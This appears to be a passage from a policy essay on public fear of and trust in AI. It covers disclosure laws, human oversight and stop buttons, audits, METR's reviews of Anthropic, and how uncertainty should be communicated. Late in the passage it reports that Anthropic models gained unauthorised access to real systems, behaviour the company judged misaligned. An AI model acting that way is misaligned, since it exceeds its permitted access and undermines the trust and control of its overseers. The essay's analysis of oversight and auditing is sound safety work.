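People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a nearly certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but only 1.4 times as much to avoid a nearly certain electric shock as to avoid an unlikely one. A government that responded to this kind of fear might spend almost as much on a remote danger as on a likely one.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein adds that precautions create risks of their own. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the next year. Similarly, banning a program that detects cancer would prevent its mistakes but leave some tumours undiscovered.

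Paul Slovic, whose research on dread appears earlier, is more sympathetic to the public. He argues that lay people care about features of a risk that death counts omit, such as whether people chose to be exposed to it. A small accident can also be a warning. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but many people took it as a sign that engineers did not understand their reactors well enough.

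The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions can also alert people to moral problems. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects only one applicant in a thousand, but everyone it wrongly rejects is disabled. Someone who is indignant about this has noticed an unfairness that the error rate does not show. Roeser does not think every fear is justified, and she wants people to examine and debate their emotions.

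These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on whether anyone can estimate the probabilities. Companies and regulators have data from hundreds of millions of miles driven by driverless cars, so a policy that ignored those data out of fear would be hard to defend. There is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Sunstein himself accepts some precautions against a catastrophe when nobody can estimate its probability.

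Still, public fear is a poor measure of how unpredictable a system is, because it also reflects worries about jobs, misuse and the companies involved. Nor does it show which restrictions people want. In experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, the autonomous assistant raised perceived threat but not support for bans. Evidence about the systems is therefore a stronger basis for precaution than polls are.

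### Rules about disclosure and humanlike design

Different rules address different causes of misplaced fear and trust. If people mistake a chatbot for a person, or lonely users come to depend on a chatbot, lawmakers can regulate how it presents itself. The European Union, California and China have all drawn up such rules.

| Rules | What users must learn | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Mark AI-generated content and disclose deepfakes |
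| California's SB 243 | That a companion chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could take it for human | Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break; have a procedure for users who mention suicide |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI (December 2025) | That they are dealing with AI, with further reminders if they seem dependent on it | Suggest a break after two hours; make it easy to leave; have a person take over if a user threatens suicide |

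The European rules began to apply in August 2026, as Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. The duty to mark AI-generated content followed on 2 December, according to BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026.

These rules should help people who don't realise that they are talking to software. They may do less for everyone else, since the people who saw some capacity for experience in ChatGPT already knew that it was an AI. Users also can't learn how often a chatbot is wrong, or on which questions, from a notice that it is artificial, so they could receive every required disclosure and still trust the chatbot's tax advice far too much.

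Since humanlike design often has little effect on trust, the stronger reason to limit it is to protect children and emotionally dependent users.

### Human oversight and the power to stop

Where people fear losing control, giving someone the power to intervene is a more direct remedy. The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design systems for these uses so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, reject their output and stop them. Article 13 requires developers to tell the organisations using these systems how accurate the systems are and what could make them less accurate.

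Most of these duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to the law (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026) that moved the deadline for most high-risk systems back by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes mostly postponed the law and left it too demanding. A job applicant might instead object to the delay, because until the new deadline software could reject her without anyone having to be able to overrule it.

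Oversight works only if the overseer notices that something is wrong. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The experiments on AI advice also suggest this, since people accepted many wrong answers even when they had to decide for themselves first.

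Speed is another problem. If an AI agent sends 100 emails a minute and its supervisor needs three minutes to spot a mistake, 300 emails will have gone out before she presses the stop button.

Perceived control can also mislead regulators. In Glass and Singer's noise experiments, a fake stop button would presumably have helped people almost as much as the real one. A company could therefore calm its customers with a stop button that responds too late to prevent harm. Regulators should measure how quickly people can stop a system rather than rely on surveys of whether users feel in control.

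### Tests, audits and incident reports

People need evidence from someone who has examined a system closely to judge what it is likely to do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test them and report serious incidents. According to Mills, the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

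In the United States, the equivalent commitments are mostly voluntary. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

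That aim is more useful than a promise to increase confidence because it concerns actual predictability. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then release several new models before the auditor reached any conclusion.

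Government testers could check AI systems without being paid by companies, but people may doubt their independence too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Voters who already distrust the president on AI may also distrust reassuring results from the centre, even when its tests are sound.

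Incident reports are valuable because they show how systems behave outside planned tests, but their completeness depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. It found a fourth only while gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, so the prospect of outside review helped to uncover an incident before METR had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

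### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how far outside evidence can currently support trust in an advanced AI company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

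That kind of reason stops holding as models improve. A learner driver may be harmless in a car that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour, but that is no reason to trust him with a faster one. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This last doubt limits how reassuring a favourable review can be. Suppose someone thinks that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. Reviewers would find such a flaw with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to:

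0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

| Chance that reviewers would find the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

An audit that finds no flaws is strong evidence of safety if the auditors would catch 90% of the flaws they look for, but very weak evidence if they would catch only 30%. Anyone reading an audit therefore needs to know how likely the auditors were to notice a problem, as well as whether they found one.

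The review was also fairly small. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had agreed in March that the risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. By the rule of three, such a short record is weak evidence about the chance of rare disasters. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

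Later reviewers had more access but could not publish much of what they saw. In October, Anthropic said it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

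The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra, who works there, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator is too friendly to a company. She also thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify. A claim that a danger is "somewhat unlikely" is hard to audit if nobody has specified what would show it to be false.

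Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It has been willing to criticise Anthropic's report publicly, which is some evidence of independence, but METR cannot stop the company from releasing a model. Bank supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive has cited as a precedent, have legal authority.

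This evidence gives people reason to think the models METR reviewed were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but much less reason to assume the same of more capable successors.

### Do officials lose trust by admitting uncertainty?

Research on other subjects suggests that officials would usually lose little trust by telling the public how uncertain all this is. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty.

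People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source. A numerical range, such as "between 3.7% and 4.1%", reduced trust less than a vague statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

Admitting that the evidence is poor may reduce trust more than giving a numerical range does. Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2022) found that people trusted a public health claim less, and were less inclined to act on it, when told that the evidence for it was weak or of uncertain quality. That reaction is reasonable, and officials who want warranted trust should accept it. AI risk is more like this case than like unemployment, because nobody can yet give a well-founded range for the chance of a catastrophe. Admitting this would be better than inventing a range.

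Openness can also reduce support for a policy while increasing trust in the people behind it. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave large samples of Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

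In another set of experiments, John Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive and balanced messages. Readers found a balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more. A government that cares only about adoption may therefore have a reason to use one-sided messages, even if people trust it less afterwards.

### Reassurance and manipulation

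That possibility strengthens the objection that managing public feeling is manipulation. The objection applies when a company changes people's feelings in ways unrelated to the reasons they have for fear or trust. Influence alone cannot be the problem, because almost any message affects how people feel, including a table of crash rates.

One test is whether the company's method would still work if the company explained it openly. The company could tell passengers that it publishes crash rates to help them decide whether to ride, but telling them that it chose a soothing voice to stop them asking about crashes would probably spoil the effect.

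Reassurance is also risky in practice, because people may lose more trust when later information contradicts it. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) had 328 British adults read a government announcement that was either certain or uncertain about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then showed them conflicting information. Trust fell more among those who had read the certain version (Cohen's *d* of 0.34), as did willingness to be vaccinated. The effect is small to moderate, and a hypothetical announcement is very different from an AI accident, but the same mechanism should apply. If a company says its system is safe and an accident follows, people learn that the system is less safe than they thought and that the company's assurances are less reliable.

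A company can weigh this danger against the trust it gains from reassurance. Suppose reassurance raises trust by 2 points on some scale, but an incident would then lower trust by 10 points more than it would have after candour. Reassurance then lowers trust on average if the chance of an incident is above 20%. A 10% chance each year becomes 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵), so reassurance that looks sensible for the next quarter can be a mistake over the life of a product.

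Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins shows how a reassurance can fail. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and in its own published assessment it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Nobody measured how the reversal affected public trust, but anyone who had believed the letter had a new reason to doubt the company's next explanation.
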